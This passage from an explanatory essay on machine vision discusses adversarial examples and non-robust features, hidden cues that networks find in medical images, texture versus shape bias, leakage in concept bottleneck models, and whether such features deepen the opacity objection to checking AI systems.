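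A filter can subtract each value's usual level, then add the first half of the resulting values and subtract the second half. Its output averages 3,072 × 0.5 = 1,536 for cats and −1,536 for dogs. If the random variations are independent, the output's standard deviation is 10 × √3,072 = 554. The averages are therefore 2.8 standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the output is correct for 99.7 percent of images.

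The same filter is easy to fool. Changing every value by one level, in whichever direction lowers the sum, reduces the average cat's sum by 3,072, from 1,536 to −1,536. Pixels in real photographs are not independent, so real patterns are unlikely to be this neat, but the example shows how a feature can be both accurate and fragile.

Ilyas and colleagues define this combination for a feature f and two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

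E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if this average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is correlated with the correct label, but small pixel changes chosen by an adversary can remove or reverse that correlation. The definition does not refer to human eyesight, so it covers imperceptible features only to the extent that people can't see changes that small.

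### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

To find out whether photographs contain useful features of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then picked a wrong category t for each training image x, and altered the image to minimize

L(x′, t), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where L is the network's loss for category t and ε limits the size of the change. The altered image x′ still looked like the original, but the network put it in category t. The researchers labelled it t and trained a new network on nothing but these altered images. To a person, the whole training set would have seemed wrongly labelled. Finally, they tested the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

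They repeated this on Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine broad categories. In one version they chose each wrong category at random, and in another they used a fixed rule, such as moving every label to the next category on the list.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
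| Altered images with random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images with fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| None (guessing) | 10% | about 11% |

The fixed rule is the harder test. Suppose it changes the label "deer" to "dog" and "dog" to "frog". The training set then contains deer with a faint dog pattern, labelled "dog", and dogs with a faint frog pattern, labelled "frog". A network that learned only from what people can see would label an ordinary photograph of a dog "frog". To label it "dog", the network has to use the faint pattern, which appeared in training only on pictures of deer. The new network gave the correct answer more than four times as often as guessing would.

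The test photographs were unaltered, so the patterns must also occur in ordinary images. The experiment shows that useful information was present and a network could use it even when the visible evidence suggested a different answer. It doesn't identify the patterns or measure how much a normally trained network depends on them when it can also use visible evidence.

### Leaks, bugs and borrowed mistakes

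Several researchers published objections in 2019. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the altered images contained faint traces of visible features. Changing a ship toward "dog" might add a little fur colour, for instance, and with random labels nothing would contradict this clue. Goh tested this by training a classifier on only ten simple weighted sums of pixels that small changes can't easily disrupt. It reached 23.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels, so leakage could explain a good part of that result. (Goh compares this with a total of 88 percent, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure.) With fixed labels the classifier got only 6.8 percent, worse than guessing. The fixed-label result is therefore harder to explain by leakage, although more complicated robust features could still have leaked.

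A different objection is that some adversarial examples contain nothing useful. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, altered images to fool one network but not ten others trained from different random weights. These alterations fooled a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for ordinary alterations of the same size. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the resulting network classified only 2.5 percent of ordinary test images correctly. For 75.9 percent, it gave the category that followed from the false labels, as expected if it had learned from the visible objects. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had only ever claimed that some adversarial examples come from useful features.

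Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the original experiment and got similar accuracies, 62.0 percent with random labels and 33.4 percent with fixed ones. They also estimated how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. For each altered image that fooled a network, they measured how much the alteration changed the average output of four other networks, which differed only in their starting weights. They divided this change by the usual difference in output between ordinary images of the two categories. A score near 1 means the alteration affects the other networks about as much as a real change of category would, while a score near 0 means the attack exploits a quirk of one network.

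When the attack could change each pixel value by at most one level out of 255, 64 percent of the successful examples scored below 0.1. The share fell to 40 percent at three levels and 0.2 percent at eight. So very weak attacks mostly exploit quirks, while stronger ones mostly use patterns that several networks have learned. The quirks were also easy to disrupt. After a random flip, crop, rotation or change of colour, 86 percent of the examples designed to fool only one network returned to their correct category, compared with 4.5 percent of ordinary adversarial examples.

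Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned what the second network in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment learns from. Wallace trained a network on unaltered images with only wrong labels, and it still did well on ordinary test images. The wrong labels were another network's mistakes, and those mistakes are informative. If a network labels a dog as a cat, that dog probably has something in common with cats, at least for that network. On this view, Ilyas and colleagues had passed one network's knowledge to another. That is a fair description, but in the version of their experiment where a fixed rule chose the labels, the rule revealed nothing about the first network, so the knowledge must have come through the faint changes to the pixels.

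### Shared by networks, or by ways of training?

If the faint patterns are in the photographs themselves, different networks should learn some of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images. The designs that learned most from these images were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network, as expected if they used the same patterns.

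All of these networks had learned from category labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also tried three methods that need no labels, such as reconstructing hidden patches of an image. In the worst case for CIFAR-10, a network trained on images with only non-robust features was 31% as accurate as one trained the same way on ordinary images. For images with only robust features, the worst result was 79%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design.

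Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not real features. Their evidence better supports the claim that the features are tied to one way of training than the claim that they are not real. A faint pattern that separates cats from dogs does little to help fill in a missing patch, so a network trained to fill in patches will probably not learn it. The pattern could still be in the photographs and help a classifier.

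Weaknesses that networks share don't always come from patterns that are meaningless to people. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples transfer better to other networks when they come from networks trained to resist small changes to their inputs. It attributes this to such networks relying on more meaningful features, which other networks also have. So transfer alone can't establish that an attack uses information that people don't see.

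*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that adversarial examples arise because feature directions inside the network overlap. If the direction for "dog" overlaps slightly with a hundred others, an attacker can add a little of each of those features and raise the reading for "dog" without adding anything specific to dogs. This could explain the relabelling experiment too, but only if different networks overlap many of the same features. This is possible, since networks trained on the same photographs face the same pressure to fit many features into limited space.

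Large current models remain easy to attack. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that small image changes could reduce the performance of a standard vision-language model from the LLaVA family to almost nothing, mainly by misleading its image encoder. This shows that the model is vulnerable, but does not establish that it uses faint patterns when it answers questions about ordinary photographs. The relabelling experiment addresses that question, but its main results come from much smaller classifiers.

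*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that changes designed to fool neural networks can also mislead classifiers that use hand-designed features such as histograms of oriented gradients (HOG).

### How invisible is invisible?

People may be slightly sensitive to changes they don't consciously notice. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs that an algorithm had altered toward different categories, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if neither showed one. People chose the photograph altered toward "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two levels out of 255. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, describes another experiment in which people guessed the labels computers had given adversarial images.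 They did well above chance for most of the images, though some of these were plainly strange rather than subtly altered.

These results don't mean that people can perceive the patterns in a practical sense. Someone who does slightly better than chance when forced to choose still couldn't point to the pattern, describe it or check a network for it.

### Faint patterns in medical images

Hidden information matters more when a network helps to diagnose patients. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the relabelling experiment with random labels on five collections of medical images. A network trained only on images that would look mislabelled to a specialist identified the type of tissue in microscope slides with 59.2 percent accuracy, compared with 11 percent for guessing. For detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, accuracy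 was 81.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Goh's objection applies here too because the labels were random, so some of this accuracy could come from traces of visible features.

The researchers also measured how networks perform without fragile features. Adversarial training searches for the most damaging small change to each image and penalizes the network if that change alters its answer. The table compares adversarial training with ordinary training on normal test images and on images degraded by blur, noise and similar distortions.

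| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, degraded | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, degraded | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Networks that could use fragile features were more accurate on images like those they had trained on, but usually much less accurate on degraded ones. Mouton and colleagues therefore recommend deciding whether to let a network use fragile features according to where it will be used. They ran all these tests on 32 × 32 pixel images, far smaller than those a radiologist would examine, and didn't try images from other hospitals.

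### Race from X-rays

In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could identify a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists had no known way of doing. The researchers trained networks on several large image collections, with categories such as Asian, Black and white, and also tested them on images from other hospitals. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient from a group than to a randomly chosen patient from outside it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

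Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out how the networks identified race. They considered differences in build and health, but body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the diagnoses associated with the images gave 0.61. Dense bone appears bright on an X-ray, so they also capped the brightest pixels to remove most of the information about bone density. The networks still had an AUC of around 0.95 for Black patients.

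Networks could predict race from X-rays that had been through a low-pass filter, which blurs the picture by keeping only coarse variation in brightness, or a high-pass filter, which keeps only fine detail. They could still do so when the high-pass filtering was so strong that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell the picture was an X-ray. Covering parts of the image did not isolate a single area responsible for the predictions.

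These tests show that the images contained information about race, spread over fine and coarse detail, and that the networks used it. The tests don't identify that information, which might have been anatomical or might have come from how hospitals take and process images of different groups of patients. Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so the results don't show that a network trained to find pneumonia uses it. A filtered image that looks blank may also still hold faint structures that people could see with more contrast.

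In 2024, William Lotter found evidence that differences in how X-rays are acquired explain at least part of networks' ability to predict race. Lotter simulated changes in settings such as contrast and the size of the area shown, using chest X-rays from two public collections, and the networks' predictions of race shifted. Some of these shifts matched differences between the racial groups' images in the collections. Correcting for such differences also reduced a known bias in which networks trained to find disease missed it more often in some groups than in others.

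### Sex from retinal photographs

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients, mainly to predict the risk of heart disease. The network could also predict a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors knew of no reliable difference between men's and women's retinas. Heat maps for the sex predictions highlighted the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and the macula (the area of sharpest vision). These maps narrow down where the information is, but they don't identify a specific feature that anyone could check.

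In 2021 Indu Ilanchezian and colleagues predicted sex from retinal images using a network that scores small patches separately and averages the scores. It did about as well as a standard network, so the arrangement of distant parts of the retina can't be essential. Patches from the optic disc mostly counted as evidence for "male", and patches from the macula as evidence for "female". In the same year, Edward Korot and colleagues found that a network was 85 percent accurate on healthy eyes but 69 percent on eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of the macula. This also suggests that the macula matters.

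In 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues trained a network to predict sex and used visualizations of what influenced it to list 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. They then tested these differences. Nine were statistically significant in a new set of images, and five of the nine held up in another. On average, men's eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and branching points, the vessels covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

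They then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the ophthalmologists had done no better than chance or a group of non-experts, but afterwards they did significantly better. This is good evidence that people can see at least some of the relevant information once they know where to look. Of the three kinds of unexpected feature, these cues were unlisted rather than imperceptible.

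Poplin's network may have used features other than these five differences, and it may not have used any of the five. A trait can differ between men and women without the network relying on it, because the network may use a more informative feature instead. To test this, researchers could darken the area around the optic disc in a photograph, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how the prediction changes.

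### Texture and shape

Networks can also differ from people in how they weigh information that both can see. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 96 percent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, chose it 22 percent of the time. The usual score from this test, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) defines it, is

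shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The shape bias formula ignores answers that name neither the shape nor the texture. A network that names the shape in 200 images, the texture in 300 and neither in 500 therefore has a shape bias of 40 percent. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also points out that the "texture" in some test images contains recognizable shapes, such as parts of the outline of the object it came from.

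In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour in turn and measured how much each loss reduced the performance of people and networks, rather than forcing a choice between cues. On this test, convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline rather than the whole, and newer designs and training methods made them less dependent on it. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. So the claim that networks prefer texture fairly describes how older networks behave when shape and texture conflict, but not vision networks in general.

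Later models are closer to people on the original test. In 2023 a Google vision transformer with 22 billion weights had a shape bias of 87 percent. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found, on a small set of images, that using language to guide a network's training also moved it toward shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that asking a vision-language model for the shape or the texture changes its answers without much loss of accuracy, which suggests that both kinds of information reach the language model.

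However, a human-like preference for shape doesn't guarantee human-like vision. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that vision-language models were much worse at recognizing abstract shapes than shapes associated with familiar objects, while people were nearly perfect on both. The study predates the strongest current models, which may do better.

Researchers can also compare people and networks by their mistakes. Two people who each classify 80 percent of images correctly would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 68 percent of them, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they actually agree in this way on 84 percent, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) used distorted images and found that people's mistakes agreed more with other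 people's than with those of almost any model. The paper's interpretation is that people share visual features that models use less, although differences in how people and models combine the same features could have a similar effect.

More accurate networks do not reliably see more like people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reported that networks that scored higher on ImageNet tended to rely less on the parts of images that people use, though training them to match people could correct this without reducing accuracy. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger and longer-trained vision transformers agreed less with people about how bad various distortions look. Yet the 22-billion-weight transformer was unusually human-like in its preference for shape, so the result depends on which aspect of vision a study measures. Agreement about broad categories may matter most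 for understanding a network's features. Colin and colleagues found that networks whose features people understood best tended to group objects as people do, while agreement about fine visual detail made no such difference.

### The dimensions people and networks use

Florian Mahner and colleagues compared people and a network more directly, in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024). They built on a task in which people see pictures of three objects and pick the odd one out. From millions of such choices, an algorithm can give every object a score on a few dozen dimensions, chosen to predict the answers. If xᵢ is the list of scores for object i, the chance that someone pairs objects i and j and rejects k is

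exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / ( exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ) )

The researchers used a network's activations to simulate the same choices, then derived dimensions for the network in the same way. An invented example with two dimensions, "animal" and "round", shows how the results can differ.

| | Ladybird | Dog | Button | Most likely odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person (animal, round) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | button |
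| Network (animal, round) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | dog |

For the person, the ladybird and the dog have a dot product of 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4, and the other two pairs have dot products of 1 and 0. The person therefore rejects the button with probability 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1) = 0.94. The network gives more weight to roundness, so it pairs the ladybird with the button. The person and the network use the same two dimensions, and anyone can see both dimensions.

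In a large-scale comparison, Mahner and colleagues found that people's choices depended mostly on semantic dimensions, such as whether something is an animal, while the network's depended mostly on visual ones, such as colour or shape. Many of the network's dimensions were easy to interpret and resembled human ones, but on closer comparison they were only approximations, and applied less consistently than the human ones to the things their names suggested.

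This method is good at finding the main ways a network groups objects, but it would probably miss the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues exploited. It uses only a few dozen dimensions, chosen to predict which objects seem alike, and these are unlikely to capture a pattern that slightly favours "cat" over "dog".

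## Can a network be held to concepts chosen in advance?

One response to features that nobody anticipated is to stop a network from basing its decisions on them. In a concept bottleneck model, the first part of the network scores an image for each concept on a list that people wrote, such as "red wings" or "hooked beak". The second part predicts the label from those scores alone. The idea was already old when Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn any standard network into one. If g is the first part and f the second, the prediction for an image x is

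ŷ = f(g(x))

To build such a network, an engineer resizes one layer to have one neuron per concept and adds a loss that penalizes wrong concept scores. Only the training images need an annotation for every concept and a label.

The list specifies which concepts the middle of the network should represent, whereas nobody specified any for AlexNet. Koh and colleagues compare writing the list to designing features by hand, but here people choose only the concepts, and training determines how the network detects them.

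There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the correct concept values in the annotations and never sees g's scores until the network is in use. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's scores. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimizing

L = L_label + λ Σ L_concept

A small λ tells the network to care mostly about the label.

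### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. In one, the network graded the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. In the other, it identified 200 species in CUB, the bird photographs that Klotz and colleagues later used. The researchers cut CUB's list of attributes to 112 and, because the annotations were noisy, gave every bird of a species the same concepts by majority vote, so that all crows were labeled as having black wings if most of them were.

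| Network | Typical error in knee grade | Bird species correct | Bird concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Standard, no concepts | 0.441 | 82.5% | 90.7%, with classifiers added afterwards |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on knee grading, plausibly because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. On bird classification, it lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points.

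Holding the network to chosen concepts also reduced errors when backgrounds changed. The researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network got 63 percent of these test images wrong, while the bottleneck networks got 48 to 50 percent wrong. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so each concept appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the background was a poor clue to which concepts were present.

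The main attraction, though, is that a person can correct a concept's score. A radiologist who sees that the network has scored a blemish as a bone spur can change that score, and f will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with the annotated values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

Corrections didn't improve the joint network for birds, and they slightly increased the error of a joint knee network trained with a small λ. If a score measures only the concept it is named after, replacing it with the correct value should not make the prediction worse.

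### Two birds with wings

Suppose a network has to tell gulls from terns and its list contains only "has wings". Both birds have wings, so the concept is useless for this task. But g might output 0.91 for every gull and 0.93 for every tern, and f could then use

tern score = 500 × (p − 0.92)

where p is the "has wings" score. Gulls get −5 and terns get 5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.7 and 99.3 percent that the bird is a tern. Anyone who checks the concept will find it correct for every image. This is leakage, in which scores that are supposed to report listed concepts carry other information.

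Joint training rewards a network for using a concept score to tell species apart. Lowering the score for gulls from 0.93 to 0.91 raises the average concept loss by 0.011, while telling the species apart lowers the label loss by 0.69. Koh and colleagues weighted the concept loss by λ = 0.01 for birds, which would reduce the 0.011 increase to about 0.0001.

Leakage also explains how a correction can do harm. If a person sees a gull's wings and raises the wing score from 0.91 to 1, the tern score rises to 40 and the network classifies the gull as a tern with complete confidence.

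Rounding every score to yes or no removes this channel. Both birds get a 1, so f cannot distinguish them without another listed concept, such as "forked tail". Rounding also discards uncertainty, since a score of 0.55 for a half-hidden beak and a score of 0.99 for a beak in full view both become 1.

### How researchers found the leak

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee networks with a single concept each. For comparison, they also predicted the grade from the radiologists' value for that concept. Averaged over the ten concepts, the typical error was 0.69 with the correct value and 0.47 with a joint network's score. A score that measured only the concept couldn't predict the grade better than the correct value does, so the joint networks must have put other information into the score. Sequential networks had an average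 error of 0.64, much closer to 0.69, which suggested that training the parts separately might solve the problem.

A network trained to predict chosen concepts can still leak other information through its scores, according to Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to answer "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?" on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so the right answer was always no. They then trained a second network to tell from the first network's scores whether each digit was odd or even. The correct concept values would have given 50 percent accuracy, but the scores gave 69 percent, even though the first network had never seen the labels "odd" and "even". A score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so a 9 and a 0 can get different scores for "4" even though neither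 is a 4.

They also tested meaningless concepts, made by cutting the space of possible images in two at random and labeling each image by the side it was on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes or no | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Scores always leaked more information about the digit than yes-or-no answers did, but a hundred meaningless yes-or-no answers still revealed a good deal. Rounding each score to a yes or no limits how much information one concept can carry, though a long list of concepts can together carry a lot.

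### The price of yes or no

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) measured what is lost without the scores by comparing bird networks whose second part received scores with ones whose second part received only a yes or no for each concept. It counted an image's concepts as correct only if all 112 were.

| What the second part receives | All concepts correct | Species correct |
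|---|---|---|
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes or no | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes or no, with each concept predicted in light of earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The second row of the table shows leakage most clearly. That network almost never got the whole list of concepts right, yet it identified the species as well as the others did. Limiting concept predictions to yes or no lowered accuracy by about three points. Most of that loss disappeared when the network predicted concepts one after another, because it could then avoid impossible combinations such as fur and scales on the same animal. Correcting the concepts improved the yes-or-no networks but quickly lowered the accuracy of the jointly trained ones.

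### Measuring leakage

Leakage is easy to miss because it usually improves accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helps it predict "male". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a distinction from information theory. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept and minimal if it keeps nothing else, and concept accuracy tests only sufficiency.

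Several recent measures therefore compare predicted concepts with true ones. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is the amount of information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another, C is the true concept, Ĉ the network's version of it and Y the label. With equal numbers of gulls and terns, the true value of "has wings" gives 0 bits about the species, and the scores 0.91 and 0.93 give 1 bit. Real scores are harder to assess. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested their own measure mainly on artificial data, and found that its stability depended on the type of classifier they used to estimate the information.

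A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which gives each concept a whole vector instead of one number. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002, but this was because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores don't explain the decision.

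### Side channels

Some designers accept that the list will be incomplete and give the network a side channel, a path that carries information from the image to the final decision without any concept labels. If "forked tail" is missing from the list, the side channel can supply whatever separates terns from gulls, so the network no longer has to encode it in "has wings". Koh and colleagues considered this in 2020 but warned that a side channel may also contain information about the listed concepts. Correcting "has wings" would then leave the side channel's information about wings unchanged.

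Adding an unlabelled neuron does not reliably keep extra information out of the neurons assigned to chosen concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, in which the label was "yes" if at least two of the concepts were. Two concepts determine the label only when they agree, which is half the time, so knowing just two allows at most 75 percent accuracy. A joint network with two concept neurons exceeded 90 percent by leaking information about the third concept through them. When the researchers added an unlabelled neuron, it did not consistently learn the missing concept, and the two labelled neurons still leaked.

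Havasi and colleagues had better results with a side channel of yes-or-no values. It made up the accuracy lost to an incomplete list, and corrections to the listed concepts remained effective in most settings. They also proposed a score for how complete a list is:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

If the concepts c give 3 bits of information about the label y, and the concepts and the image x together give 4, completeness is 0.75. The fourth bit is information that the network could use but the concepts don't capture.

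*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a case in which a side channel worked roughly as it should. On pictures of clothing, its output barely varied for trousers, which the listed concepts could identify, but varied a lot for shirts and T-shirts, which they couldn't.

The problem of corrections is still under study. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026) treat the concepts and the side channel's values as jointly Gaussian, so that a correction to one shifts the others. For a single concept c and a single side-channel value r, the rule is

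change in r = (covariance of r and c / variance of c) × change in c

If the concept has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with r, raising the concept by 2 raises r by 1.2. This keeps the side channel consistent with the correction, but it doesn't show what r represents. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) says the concepts in its own extra path have "unclear meanings". Designers add a side channel because the task needs features outside the list, and nothing in the design prevents those features from being unnamed or imperceptible.

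### Finding the concepts first and naming them later

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) found concepts before naming them, reversing the usual order. They trained an SAE on CLIP's image vectors, named each of its directions with the closest of 20,000 common English words, and trained a linear classifier on the SAE's activations. The table compares this classifier's accuracy with that of a classifier trained directly on CLIP's vectors and that of the best method they tested that chooses its concepts first.

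| Images | Directly on CLIP | Concepts discovered first | Concepts chosen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.3% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| Places365 | 53.4% | 53.5% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.3% | 67.5% | 69.1% |

Discovering the concepts first therefore cost little, and the same dictionary served all four collections.

The names were less dependable. Two features got the name "bridges", though one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those phrases to the vocabulary fixed this, while removing "bridge" changed the names to "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. For one picture, "toaster" counted towards "junkyard", apparently because of a corroded surface. In a user study, features whose directions were far from any word often had no consistent theme.

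The names were still good enough to help fix a classifier. Rao and colleagues trained one on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. When they kept only the concepts whose names related to birds, accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 57.5 to 71.3 percent. This kind of repair depends on correct names, because the researchers would have kept a pond feature misnamed "duck".

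But this method no longer holds the network to concepts chosen in advance. The SAE determines what the classifier can use, and naming a feature later doesn't limit what it responds to. The classifier also receives the strength of each activation, which can carry extra information just as 0.91 and 0.93 did. Klotz and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was active, partly so that a feature whose strength encodes several concepts would not score well.

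### Reading the tail from the head

Even a strict list with yes-or-no answers and no side channel doesn't restrict how the first part of the network detects each concept. In the bird experiments, every photograph of a species had the same 112 answers, and each species had its own combination. A network could therefore recognize a crow by any feature, listed or not, and then output the crow's answers. Eight yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish 200 species, since 2⁸ = 256. Havasi and colleagues' best yes-or-no network got every concept right for 81.4 percent of images and the species right for 81.7 percent, nearly the same share, as one would expect if it worked this way.

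Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, investigated how much of the reported accuracy depends on such shortcuts. They used the original annotations, in which one online worker per photograph had described what was visible. These matched the species-wide answers only about 82 percent of the time, sometimes because a feature such as the bird's legs was hidden. A classifier given the original annotations identified the species correctly 37.5 percent of the time, compared with the over 70 percent reported for widely used bottleneck models. The 37.5 percent isn't a strict limit, because the annotations contain mistakes and a network may detect shades of colour that yes-or-no answers leave out, but it is low enough to suggest that most of these models use more than the listed concepts.

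Much of the extra information came from looking at the whole bird. When the researchers forced the network to compute each score from a small patch of the image, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the species from the scores fell from 72 to 43 percent. But the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often still came from patches on the head. The head can identify the species, and when all birds of a species share the same answers, the species determines the answers about the tail. In a concept embedding model, covering the part of the bird that a concept described barely changed that concept's score. Margeloiu and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2021, when their heat maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, though they cautioned that such maps might not suit these networks.

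Each knee X-ray had its own concept annotations, so a network couldn't get every concept right just by recognizing the grade. Doctors also already used the listed concepts to define the grade. A fixed list reduces accuracy least in tasks like this. Where the list is incomplete, enforcing it strictly lowers accuracy, and relaxing it lets in features that nobody chose. In both cases, the list restricts what the last step receives much more than what the network measures in the image. To find out whether a "red wing" score depends on the wing, someone still has to cover the wing or change its colour and see whether the score changes.

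## Do features outside any designed vocabulary strengthen the opacity objection?

A list of chosen concepts can't keep unexpected features out of a vision network, so anyone who checks the network has to deal with them. In 2012, the opacity objection rested mainly on the fact that nobody had chosen AlexNet's weights. What researchers have since found inside networks allows a more specific argument:

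1. To check a system, people must state what it relies on.
2. People can state only what their concepts cover.
3. Vision networks rely on features outside those concepts.
4. So people cannot check part of what vision networks do.

The conclusion follows only if "concepts" has the same meaning in every step. If the word means the designed vocabulary, networks clearly rely on features outside it, but people can also state many things that the vocabulary leaves out. If it means every concept people could learn, nobody has shown that a network relies on a feature outside them. The argument is most plausible if "concepts" means those people have when they check the system. The conclusion is then about what people can check today, and it may hold for some kinds of unexpected feature but not others.

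### Checking without knowing the features

People can estimate how often a network fails without knowing anything about its features, by running it on a random sample of the images it will be used on and counting the mistakes. If it makes none on n images, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, because a network with a failure rate of 3/n would make no mistakes on the sample only about 5 percent of the time. For 3,000 X-rays, the limit is about 0.1 percent. The calculation is the same whether the network uses bone spurs or a pattern too faint to see.

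Accuracy measured on a sample holds only for images like those in the sample. Testing CLIP on ordinary dog photographs would not have revealed that adding dollar signs makes it label a dog as a piggy bank. To predict how a network will perform at another hospital, or against someone trying to fool it, people need some idea of what it relies on, because its accuracy will fall if that changes.

How much they need to know also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, considers models that scientists use to explain phenomena. She argues that the more harm errors could do, the more strictly scientists should validate a model against the outside world and the more transparency they should demand about its inferences. By the same reasoning, testing on a sample of images might be enough for a program that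 sorts holiday photographs, but not for one that reads X-rays.

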